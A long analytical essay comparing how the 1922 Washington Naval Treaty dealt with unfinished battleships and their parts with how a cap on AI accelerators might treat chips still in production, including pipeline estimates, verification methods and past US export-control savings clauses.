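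Japan met the deadline with only eight days to spare. In January 1925 it ordered the *Tosa* to be sunk, but a storm stopped the first attempt on 6 February and the explosives failed on 8 February. Sailors then went aboard and opened the valves in the ship's engine room, and it sank on the morning of 9 February.

### Six battleships broken up on the slipway

The six battleships of the *South Dakota* class, each 43,200 tons with twelve 16-inch guns, would have been the most powerful in the American fleet, but none was launched.

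| Ship | Yard | Keel laid | Complete when work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *South Dakota* | New York Navy Yard | March 1920 | 38.5% |
| *Indiana* | New York Navy Yard | November 1920 | 34.7% |
| *Montana* | Mare Island Navy Yard | September 1920 | 27.6% |
| *North Carolina* | Norfolk Navy Yard | January 1920 | 36.7% |
| *Iowa* | Newport News (private) | May 1920 | 31.8% |
| *Massachusetts* | Quincy (private) | April 1921 | 11.0% |

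All six ships stayed on their slipways until the navy sold them for scrap in October and November 1923, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS South Dakota (BB 49)*. The navy had suspended work on the *South Dakota* in February 1922 but did not cancel her until 17 August 1923, the day the treaty took effect, according to MaritimeQuest's *South Dakota BB-49*. The New York yard therefore had two slipways occupied for eighteen months by ships it could neither finish nor remove.

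According to *South Dakota (Battleship No. 49)* (Evans and Cressman, 2022), the Steel Scrap Corporation of Philadelphia bought the hull on 25 October 1923 and reported on 15 November 1924 that it had finished dismantling the ship. Breaking up a ship that was less than 40% complete took almost thirteen months, which suggests that the eighteen-month deadline was fairly tight. The four unfinished battlecruisers that the navy did not convert were also scrapped.

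### Guns, armour and boilers

The treaty was much less strict about parts than about hulls. A navy could remove a ship's guns and keep them, and even the rules on breaking up ships allowed it to remove machinery and armour instead of destroying them. The ban on turning condemned ships back into warships applied to the ships themselves, so it didn't prevent a navy from using their parts in other ships.

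All three navies took advantage of this. Earlier sections described the American guns that went to coast defence and the British ones that went into the *Nelson* and *Rodney*. The *Tosa*'s guns went to the Japanese army, which installed one of her turrets near Busan, Korea, in 1930 and another on Tsushima island in 1933.

The US Navy used boilers from the *South Dakota* class to modernise six older battleships, and armour from the class to strengthen others. The armour was legal if it went on the decks as protection against aircraft, within the 3,000-ton allowance. The boilers are harder to justify, because the treaty allowed a navy to reconstruct its retained ships only for defence against aircraft and submarines. The navy could have argued that replacing worn-out boilers was repair, which the treaty's rules on reconstruction do not mention.

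Some parts made for the scrapped ships outlasted the treaty. According to Military Wiki, which is not a very reliable source, armour plates made for the *Montana* went to the Panama Canal in 1941 or 1942 to protect the locks. In 1938, American designers planning a new class of battleships at first assumed they would use the 16-inch guns left over from the *South Dakota* class. They dropped the idea only because two navy departments had misunderstood each other and the new turrets needed a lighter gun.

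The stored parts probably didn't undermine the treaty while it was in force, because the treaty controlled the number of ships and a gun is of little use at sea without a ship. But the parts could shorten the time a navy needed to build a new ship once it was allowed to. Leaving stored parts uncontrolled would be a greater risk for a limit on equipment whose most valuable component is small and easy to store.

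### Paying for cancelled work

In November 1924 the US Navy published its accounts, which the Press's *Ships Scrapped* (1924) summarised.

| The eleven unfinished American ships | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Spent before work stopped | 154,000,000 |
| Expected total cost if finished | 462,000,000 |
| Income from scrap | 616,000 |

The navy got back 40 cents for every $100 it had spent. Shipbreakers paid an average of about $56,000 for each half-built ship, slightly less than the $60,000 the navy received for each of sixteen worn-out battleships.

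Officials expected the disposal to cost $25 million in total, including payments still due for cancelled construction contracts. They did not say how much of this would go to the builders. Finishing the ships would have cost another $308 million, about twelve times as much.

These figures also add to the previous section's comparison of converting the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* with building new carriers. If the whole $25 million came from the eleven unfinished ships, cancelling one cost about $2.3 million on average. Including that avoided cost raises the estimated saving from each conversion from $4.7 million to nearly $7 million. Scrap income of $56,000 a hull makes almost no difference. The saving might be higher still for a hull in a private yard, since the government owed no compensation to its own navy yards.

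The $154 million is less than half of the $330 million that Hughes gave the conference for all fifteen unfinished ships, and the four that survived cost too little to account for the difference. The two carrier hulls had cost $6.7 million each, and the *West Virginia* about $15 million. Hughes may have included work that the navy had ordered but not yet paid for. A later U.S. Senate document put the value of all the American ships scrapped, old and new, at about $300 million. A government that wants credit for its sacrifices has a reason to choose the larger number, so an agreement that compensates owners for money spent has to define what counts as spending.

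In January 1923, the U.S. Congress's *An Act Making appropriations for the Navy Department and the Naval Service* (1923) provided money to repay contractors for the extra expense of late deliveries and payments, but only for materials for ships that the treaty allowed the navy to finish. Suppliers for the condemned ships had to wait for a settlement of their cancelled contracts.

The British government was secretive about its payments. In December 1921 a member of Parliament asked whether the House would learn how much money had been "thrown away" on the four battlecruisers, and Leo Amery, an Admiralty minister, replied that it certainly would (Hansard, 1921). A year later, another Admiralty spokesman said that the government had compensated warship builders for broken contracts in "a few isolated cases", covering lost profits and overheads, but he refused to publish what each firm had received,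 saying that publication was not in the public interest (Hansard, 1922). It is unclear what Japan paid its builders.

Workers seem to have done worse than their employers. During the 1921 exchange, a Mr Barnes asked whether men who lost wages would receive compensation, as the firms would. Amery would not discuss it, and the payments the Admiralty later described were for the firms. Japan could at least move men to smaller warships, as its naval construction chief had promised.

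British yards were left with less work. An article from *The Engineer* in Rockwell and Heffernan's digest estimated that the treaty had cut the naval tonnage expected soon from about 190,000 to 70,000, and had ended any hope of large orders for years. The government's own dockyards could not build ships as big as the *Nelson* and *Rodney*, so private firms competed keenly for the two contracts. The article added that industry leaders still expected arms limitation to help the economy in the long run. Compensating the buyers and makers of AI chips, which a later section covers, would raise the same question of who counts as having suffered a loss.

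### How each navy checked on the others

The treaty had no inspectors and did not require a government to report that it had scrapped a ship. Its notification rules covered new construction, both replacements for a party's own ships and warships built for countries outside the treaty. The powers had to rely on what they could see and what other governments chose to tell them.

Outsiders could see much of the disposal work. Fifty thousand people watched five tugs tow the unfinished *Tosa* out of Nagasaki in August 1922. In January 1925 the US Office of Naval Intelligence reported that workers at Kure had removed everything they could from her, and that the navy meant to fill her with sand and gravel and sink her in deep water. The information probably came from the naval attaché in Tokyo, an officer posted to the embassy to follow the Japanese navy. The report was right about her fate and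 reached Washington before she sank.

Governments also volunteered information. The Japanese embassy in Washington published a plan that named the dockyards where Japan would remove the turrets from particular old ships and break the ships up. The Evening Post's *Naval Reduction* (1923) reported that, a week after the treaty took effect, the Japanese embassy in London issued a statement on the ships Japan was dismantling and the sailors it was releasing. Governments gave up little by sharing this information, since they were scrapping the ships anyway, and it made rivals more likely to comply.

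The American appropriation act of January 1923 was another kind of evidence. This public law, passed seven months before the treaty took effect, limited the money for building warships to those the treaty allowed. To restart work on a *South Dakota*, the navy would have had to ask Congress for the money in public.

The reports did not always agree. The American embassy's dispatch of December 1922 listed four Japanese hulls on which work had stopped and eleven ships partly dismantled. Three months later, Amery told the Commons that Japan had stopped work on two ships, removed the armament from five and taken eight out of service (Hansard, 1923). *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps* reported that by August the US Navy Department counted nine old ships without their armament.

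Differing definitions probably explain most of this. Japan had laid four keels besides the *Mutsu*'s, but it was converting two of those ships into carriers, and the British seem to have left them out. "Partly dismantled" could also mean less than removing all the guns. Nobody appears to have accused Japan of hiding a ship, but a standard form listing each ship's name and condition would have settled the matter.

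In July 1923 *Naval Disarmament*, a newspaper cable report, stated that Britain had already scrapped all the ships it had promised to. The Navy Department's summary a month later listed 24 old British ships for scrapping, of which Britain had disabled 18 and sold 17. Four of the 24 were probably the ships Britain could keep until the *Nelson* and *Rodney* were ready, so the report overstated Britain's progress only slightly.

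When the eighteen months ended, the US Navy sent the State Department a list of 24 American ships that it had scrapped and sold, ten of them unfinished. TIME's *National Affairs 18th Mensiversary* reported that the navy had sunk another three, including the *Washington*, as targets. A foreign government could check most of this by sending someone to inspect a few slipways.

It could not have checked much else that way. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could exceed a ship's weight limit by perhaps 30% before the cheating became obvious. Stored parts were even harder to count from outside, and the treaty did not require navies to disclose how many guns they had kept or where.

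## Where AI accelerators are between order and use

A foreign naval attaché could follow most of the scrapping of 1923 and 1924 by watching a few dockyards. AI accelerators are harder to follow because each one passes through several companies and countries before anyone uses it. The chip pipeline is all the accelerators that have been ordered but are not yet in use. Whoever drafts a cap has to know roughly how many chips are at each step on the cutoff date, who owns them and who has a record of them.

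### From an order to a running chip

In August 2026 Amazon's cloud business agreed to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the two years to July 2028. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, announced the deal on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Most of those GPUs had not been made yet. Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them, so when it gets a large order it reserves memory and factory capacity, sometimes years ahead.

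Manufacturing begins when TSMC starts a wafer, a silicon disc that will hold several dozen processor dies. The factory moves wafers in numbered lots and builds up the circuits layer by layer, then tests the dies and cuts them apart. Meanwhile SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, the three memory companies Epoch AI names, makes the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory on a shared base. TSMC controls nearly all of the capacity for the main method, which it calls CoWoS. Packaging turns these parts into an accelerator, which the factory can then test and give a serial number.

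A server maker then builds the accelerators into racks. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that dominated sales in 2025 and early 2026, go into racks of 72, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's two million would fill about 27,800 such racks, which inspectors could count much more easily than chips. Each rack travels to a data centre, usually through customs and sometimes through a warehouse. Technicians connect it to power, cooling and the network, then run it under load. If it works, the buyer formally accepts it.

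Only the last of these steps has good public evidence on timing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies brought Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor needed. Both figures assume the building already has electricity. Companies rarely publish how long the factory steps take, so the entries with an asterisk below are rough estimates.

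| Stage | Usual time | Usual owner | Usual place | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Weeks to several years | Nobody, since there is no chip | None | Contracts, prepayments, company filings |
| Wafer processing | 3 to 4 months* | TSMC | Taiwan, with some in the United States | Lot numbers and start dates |
| HBM manufacture, in parallel | 4 to 6 months* | Memory company | Mostly South Korea | Stacks delivered to each packaging plant |
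| Packaging and testing | About 2 months* | Chip designer | Mostly Taiwan | Packages started and finished, test results, serial numbers |
| Server assembly | About 1 month* | Designer, server maker or cloud company | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | List of chips in each rack |
| Shipping and customs | Days to weeks* | Seller or buyer, depending on the contract | Two or more countries | Freight papers, export and import entries |
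| Warehouse | None to many months* | Server maker or buyer | Country of use, or one on the way | Stock and insurance records |
| Installation, power-up and acceptance | 1 to 3 months | Cloud company or its financier | Country of use | Site inventory, power connection, acceptance certificate |

The ownership column is the least certain, since contracts decide when title (legal ownership) passes, and most of them are secret. Google, for example, designs its chips in outline, Broadcom completes the design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google then buys them from Broadcom. Nvidia sells many GPUs to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and may record a sale before the cloud company receives them.

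The company that uses a chip often never owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A half-made GPU that Anthropic will later use might therefore belong to TSMC, Nvidia, a server maker or Amazon on the cutoff date. If a cap applied to each company's holdings, a register would have to list each chip's owner and customer. Otherwise, companies could keep chips out of their own totals by delaying the transfer of title.

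### Orders that run years ahead

The newest detailed accounts are in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, which covers the quarter to 26 July 2026. By then, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $279 billion for components and capacity. Of this, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in the next fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after, and $12 billion later. The total had been $119 billion three months earlier, and most of the increase was for memory.

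The previous autumn, the same kind of commitment came to $50.3 billion, according to a copy of Nvidia's results at Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia then expected to pay nearly all of it within about fifteen months, according to its filing, as quoted on a web page titled *Primary documents*. By November 2026 the figure was apparently $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). So in one year Nvidia's commitments grew almost eightfold and extended much further into the future.

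Nvidia spent $24.1 billion on the products it sold in the July quarter. At that rate, $279 billion would last 11.6 quarters, or nearly three years. A savings clause that protected every existing contract would therefore let in roughly three years of new supply. The amount might be somewhat smaller in practice, because some of the money reserves factory capacity or pays for memory that Nvidia has not yet assigned to a particular chip. But a company that expected a cap could sign more such contracts very quickly.

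The word "order" also covers agreements that vary greatly in how firm they are. By August every major cloud company had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin. A less firm example is a planned site in Ohio, which Nvidia expects to hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs for OpenAI, but whose first buildings should be ready only in fiscal 2029. Some arrangements are closer to permission to buy, such as the American deal described in *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), which would allow the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

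### Estimating how much is half made

Nvidia's inventory in July was $31.6 billion, or about four months' worth of what it was selling (31.6 ÷ 24.1 = 1.3 quarters). This includes parts, partly finished products and finished ones, some of them for gaming. It probably leaves out most wafers still in TSMC's machines, and it certainly leaves out GPUs that Nvidia has sold but nobody has switched on.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it took two, only about 12 million were. That means between 20% and 40% of all the AI computing power ever sold was not yet in use. The total had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold in 2025, and the idle chips amounted to between 30% and 60% of a year's supply.

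It is unclear how many of them were waiting for a building or electricity. Nvidia calls land, power and buildings the "next critical phase" of AI construction, and Egan reports that limited energy supplies hold back American companies' plans. Public tracking of individual sites doesn't help much because it misses most of the chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found 460,904 GPUs of Nvidia's older Hopper generation in use and 1,328 being installed, which is only about one in nine of the roughly four million Hoppers Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

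A rough estimate for every stage is still possible. If output were constant, a four-month stage would hold 4/12 of a year's supply, or 33%. But output is growing, and the factories are already working on the larger deliveries of the coming months. Kerravala reported that Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, and Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar rises by about 30% a year. Together these figures imply that the computing power supplied grows about 2.3-fold a year. The last column below uses a more cautious assumption, that it doubles each year.

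| Stage | Assumed months | Share of a year's supply if output is constant | Share if output doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 4 | 33% | 62% |
| Packaging and testing | 2 | 17% | 26% |
| Server assembly | 1 | 8% | 12% |
| Shipping, customs and storage | 1 | 8% | 11% |
| Installation and power-up | 2 | 17% | 21% |
| Total | 10 | 83% | About 130% |

The last column gives amounts as a percentage of the past twelve months' output. If output doubles every year, total output up to *t* months from now is 2 × 2^(*t*/12) times that year's output. Wafers now in process will leave the server factory as finished racks in three to seven months, so they amount to 2 × 2^(7/12) − 2 × 2^(3/12) = 3.00 − 2.38, or 62%. For racks that have already left the factory, *t* is negative. Racks now being installed left one to three months ago, so they amount to 1.89 − 1.68, or 21%. HBM has no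 row of its own because the memory companies make it at the same time as TSMC processes the wafers.

The total in the pipeline depends heavily on the assumed times. With three months for wafers and one for installation, it falls to about 105% of what the industry delivered in the previous year. With four months for wafers and five for installation, it rises to almost 160%.

Suppose the industry delivers 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's expectation that the world's stock would double or triple. On 31 December, about 40 million would be running and about 39 million would be in the pipeline. A cap that exempted the pipeline would let the stock nearly double after the cutoff date. A similar exemption for unfinished warships would have let the American battle fleet of 1921 more than double.

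Packaging capacity provides a rough check on the estimate. Analysts expect TSMC to be able to package 110,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If each wafer yields about 15 accelerators, and each accelerator counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, as Google's TPUv7 does in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, that is 3.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents a month. The table implies 3.6 million (12% of 30 million). The figures are close enough to suggest that the estimate is about the right size, though errors in the assumptions could be cancelling out.

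### How a false declaration would show

A company might lie about how many unfinished chips it has. It would declare too few if they counted against its limit, or too many if the agreement let it finish whatever it had started, much as Britain got full credit in 1921 for four ships it had barely begun.

An inspector could catch the first kind of lie by comparing the parts that went into the factories with the accelerators that came out. HBM and packaging are the best inputs to check. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025 but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI. Most of the remaining dies went into phones, computers and other products, so a count of wafers alone would include many chips that the cap did not cover.

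Suppose an accelerator needs eight stacks of memory. In one quarter, the memory companies report delivering 8.8 million stacks to the plants that package the accelerator, and the designer declares the following.

| Use of the memory | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 finished accelerators | 8.00 |
| 20,000 unfinished accelerators | 0.16 |
| In store | 0.10 |
| Ruined in packaging (2%) | 0.18 |
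| Unexplained | 0.36 |
| Total delivered | 8.80 |

The unexplained stacks are enough for 45,000 accelerators. The designer could claim that packaging ruined 6% of the stacks instead of 2%, but the packaging plant's test results would show whether that was true. An inspector could then repeat the calculation with processor dies. To hide the 45,000 accelerators, the designer would need matching false records from the foundry, the packaging plant and a memory company that is probably in another country.

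Declaring too many unfinished chips is harder to catch on the cutoff date, because a contract or a reserved place in the factory can look like work under way. It becomes easier to detect later, because wafers that TSMC had actually started by that date would become finished racks within about seven months. If racks kept arriving in the ninth month, somebody had started new wafers or held parts back. The lot numbers would help inspectors tell which, if they had copied them on the cutoff date, before anyone had a reason to change them.

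All this depends on access to company records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses public information to estimate how much of each part the leading designers use every quarter, which helps catch large errors. But in most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales, the high figure is twice the low one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed that the company had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, a good estimate by the standards of outside research but 460,000 GPUs too low.

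Parts made before the counting started are another weakness. A processor die is about the size of a postage stamp, so a company could store thousands of them in a cupboard, and records of deliveries after the cutoff date would not include them. The first declaration would need a physical count of stored dies and memory. China's own production is a further gap, since the records of TSMC and the three memory companies cover little of it. That production is still fairly small. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total for the five sellers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

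Finished servers are harder to track than unfinished ones because they leave the few factories where everything is on record. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. A customs entry shows only what someone declared, so an inspector would still have to find the rack at its destination and read the serial numbers.

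Chips in use also need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's plans for the Ohio site include 4.25 gigawatts for 1.5 million GPUs, or about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 45,000 missing accelerators would draw nearly 130 megawatts when running, enough for about 100,000 American homes. Their owner would struggle to hide that from the power company for long unless the chips were spread over many sites. Chips stored in a warehouse would draw no power, so electricity use would not reveal them.

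### What is harder than in 1921, and what is easier

The biggest difference is how fast chips are made. A battleship took three years or more to build, and the hulls that navies stopped working on in 1922 were still on their slipways when the treaty took effect eighteen months later. Chips from a wafer that TSMC started on the day of signing would be running in a data centre within a year. If governments took eighteen months to ratify a chip agreement and production kept doubling each year, factories would make 3.7 times as many chips before the limit applied as they had in the year before signing. A chip agreement could hardly work without a voluntary halt like the one that helped the naval treaty, or a cutoff date set at the start of the talks.

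Such a halt would be much harder to order. Navy Secretary Denby was able to stop work on fourteen ships at once because his own department had ordered them all and they were all in American yards. Most accelerators belong to private companies, and most of the work on them happens in Taiwan and South Korea. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to bind factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and the United States does not formally recognise as a state. None of the powers at the 1921 conference depended on a shipyard in a territory whose status was disputed in this way.

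Delay would also reduce a chip's value more than a warship's. The US Navy could leave the *West Virginia* idle and still finish her later as a good battleship. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's chips stay in service for three to six years, so eighteen months in storage would use up between a quarter and a half of an accelerator's working life. Nvidia also releases a better model every year. But the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was short, and a cap would reduce supply further. A cap might therefore raise the value of chips that their owners could legally use, while identical chips in storage lost value. Companies would fight hard over which chips the cap allowed them to use.

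An accelerator's progress through production is easier to measure than that of the *Mutsu* or the half-built American hulls. Accelerators of one model are identical and go through the same steps, so an inspector can report that a batch has completed a certain step without estimating what percentage of the work is done. Factory computers already record when each batch completes a step.

The small number of factories helps even more. Hughes's abandoned ban on battleship parts would have been hard to check because many separate workshops made them. Outside China's own production, one foundry and three memory companies make the most important parts of an accelerator. Inspectors at perhaps a few dozen plants could track nearly all the supply, but a year later they might have to visit thousands of data centres to find the same chips.

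Unfinished chips are also less likely than unfinished warships to go to waste. A half-built battleship was useful only to the navy that had ordered it, and once the treaty was in force that navy could not sell it abroad. Nvidia describes its systems as "fungible", meaning that a GPU intended for one customer can work just as well for another. If one company had reached its limit, another with room under its own could take the order.

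Governments could probably count unfinished chips more accurately than the navies counted unfinished ships, but they would have far less time and more trouble stopping work on the chips.

### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Some critics think the naval comparison is fundamentally wrong. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI, which they regard as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They point out that one model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email, and an inspector would see no change in what its owner possesses. In their view, countries really compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and inspectors can't cap any of these.

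They are right about models and engineers. But a cap on chips limits how much equipment exists, so an inspector doesn't need to know what a model is doing, just as the 1922 treaty didn't require anyone to know where a battleship was going. Egan draws the same distinction between computing hardware and know-how.

Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible of the inputs to AI. They want the United States to keep it from China with strict export controls, including controls on chips already in circulation. That policy needs much of the same tracking as a cap, including how many chips the factories make and where those chips go. If smuggling makes a cap impossible to enforce, it must badly weaken export controls too. Export controls do have one advantage, in that a country can impose them alone, whereas under a cap it would have to let a rival's inspectors see its own chips.

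The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes a related objection, that "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." Its reason is that the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what the model can do. That is true, but a cap on chips would not count parameters. The H100-equivalent measures chips roughly as tonnage measured ships. Epoch AI calculates it from a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit numbers, but the results are usually similar.

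A better objection is that the same chips can do more each year as algorithms improve, so even a perfect count would be a poor measure of AI capability. Tonnage had this problem too, since a new battleship was much more capable than an old one of the same weight, but naval design improved much more slowly than algorithms do. A cap on chips would slow AI progress but would not hold AI capability at any particular level.

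### Did the naval limits bind only those who kept them?

The R Street Institute also uses the naval treaty as a warning. It argues that Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while the other powers had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. On this view, a treaty restrains the members that honour it, which gives an advantage to whichever member leaves first.

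This is partly true. Japan broke the rules even before it left the treaty, as the rebuilding of the *Kaga* shows, and ten years without orders did lasting harm to British shipyards. But Japan gave notice in 1934 and remained bound until the end of 1936, so the other powers had two years' warning. Congress, not the treaty, kept the American carrier fleet small in the 1920s by not funding all the tonnage the treaty allowed.

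The British figures from 1922 suggest that the treaty made the United States stronger in capital ships relative to Japan. The United States would have twice as many as Japan with the treaty, but only about 1.8 times as many without it. This also counts against the objection, which assumes that the honest powers would have been relatively stronger without a treaty. The Americans could perhaps have built even more in a long race, but their voters did not want to pay for one.

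For chips, the risk depends mainly on who controls the factories. If China left an agreement tomorrow, it would have to rely largely on its own production, which is a small share of world output. The United States and its partners could expand much faster, so for now China has more reason to worry about an American withdrawal than the United States has to worry about a Chinese one. This could change during a long agreement. Egan reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key supplies might weaken over five to ten years.

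Unfinished chips make a sudden exit from a cap more dangerous. When Japan left the naval treaty, it still needed years to build a battleship. A country with its own packaging plants and a store of processor dies and memory could have finished chips running in about six months, on the times assumed above. A two-year notice period like the one in the 1922 treaty would give little protection, because the country could package the stored parts in secret and announce its withdrawal afterwards.

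## How export controls and the Montreal Protocol treated orders already placed

Nobody has had to apply a cap to half-made AI chips. But the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of AI chips several times since 2022, and each time some were already on order or on their way to China. Its rules control who may buy chips rather than how many may exist, but the department still has to decide which pending orders and shipments may go ahead. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is closer to a cap because it limited how much each country could produce. Its negotiators had to decide what to do about chemical plants still under construction.

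### Goods already at the dock

The department issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and officials would normally refuse one. A savings clause in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) let goods already being shipped travel under the old rules if they left before 7 November. On 7 October, the goods had to be "on dock for loading", on a ship or the barge taking them out to it, or travelling to a port.

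Whether a chip needed a licence depended only on where it was. The clause exempted a chip on a lorry to the port but not an identical one in a warehouse, even if the customer had already paid for it. It did not protect orders, deposits or unfinished goods. By the previous section's estimate, an accelerator takes about ten months to get from wafer to use, and the clause covered only part of the one month spent on shipping and storage.

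The deadline applied to departure, so the length of the voyage did not matter. The drafting was a little careless. One sentence required export "before November 7", and the next required a licence for goods not exported "before midnight, on November 7". A shipment that left at noon on November 7 would, on the natural reading, have met the second deadline but missed the first.

The bureau also used 7 October as the clause's test date for every item. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, but most of those on chips took effect on 21 October. Chips that reached the dock on the 15th therefore needed no licence if their ship sailed on the 20th, before the chip controls started, but they needed one if it sailed on the 22nd.

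Nvidia and its American rival AMD probably benefited little from the clause. The government had already restricted some of their exports through notices sent in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

A separate temporary licence covered chips that passed through China on their way to customers elsewhere. From 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023, companies based outside China and certain other countries could continue assembling, testing and distributing advanced chips in China. The exporter had to record the name, address and headquarters location of each company that received the goods in China. The licence was much more generous than the savings clause because it lasted more than five months and covered unfinished goods. The bureau could allow this because the chips were supposed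 to leave China again.

### Rules with a delay

The bureau gave exporters more warning the next time. It announced wider chip controls in October 2023, and they took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The longest delay came with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

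They never had to, because the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The delay was not the only reason the rule failed, since a new government can also withdraw a rule that is already in force. But this one was easier to drop because most of its compliance dates had not arrived.

For the next eighteen months the rule was on the books but not enforced, which caused confusion. An exporter could easily have thought that an older requirement, from November 2023, had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 the bureau had to explain that the older requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

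The bureau finally removed the Diffusion Rule with a new rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Qualifying shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period, about the same as in 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

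The rule also applies to chips that are already installed, which is more unusual. It covers data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power over the internet. The threshold is 12 million on the Bureau of Industry and Security's performance scale, or about 760 H100s at 15,824 each. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions", according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

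That threat leaves unclear whether carrying on without a licence would itself be illegal or would only endanger the data centre's future supply of chips. Morrison Foerster also describes some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind as "contestable". Anyone who writes a savings clause for existing business may therefore first have to settle whether that business was lawful under the old rules.

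### The H20, banned overnight

Nvidia designed the H20, a version of its Hopper chips, for China to comply with the earlier controls. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 there, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips). The government notified Nvidia directly instead of publishing a rule, and the public learned of the requirement when Nvidia disclosed it on 15 April. Nvidia could still apply for licences, but it was unclear whether the government would grant any, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

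Nvidia got no relief for chips it had already made. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the controls "did not provide a grace period to allow us to sell through our inventory". She pointed out that the previous administration had approved H20 sales and that the chip had been on the market for more than a year.

| Nvidia's H20 business | Billions of dollars |
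|---|---|
| Sales from late January 2025 to the notice on 9 April | 4.6 |
| Sales it could not make between the notice and 27 April | 2.5 |
| Further sales it expected to lose by late July | about 8 |
| First estimate of the charge, in April | up to 5.5 |
| Charge it recorded, in May | 4.5 |

The charge covered stock, along with parts and manufacturing that Nvidia had promised to buy for orders it had already received. The government had stopped the sales, but Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers still bound it. In 1922 the navies cancelled their own orders and settled with the builders, but Nvidia had to absorb the loss itself. The charge leaves out the profit Nvidia would have made, so it understates what the ban cost the company.

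The final charge was $1 billion less than the highest estimate because Nvidia could reuse some materials. Kress did not say which, but they were probably parts not yet built into H20s. If so, a ban does less damage to goods early in production, and anyone compensating owners should wait to see what the owners can salvage.

The table also suggests how much a savings clause would have let through. Nvidia had sold about $64 million of H20s a day in the ten weeks before the notice. Over the rest of the quarter, which was less than three weeks, it would have sold roughly $130 million a day, perhaps partly because customers expected a ban. Thirty days' grace for every existing order would have allowed around $3.5 billion of sales, made up of the $2.5 billion for the rest of the quarter and twelve days at the rate Nvidia expected for the next one. A clause like the one from 2022, which covered only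 goods at the port or on their way, would have allowed far less. The government presumably knew that even a short delay would send many more chips to China, and its stated concern was that someone would put them in a supercomputer.

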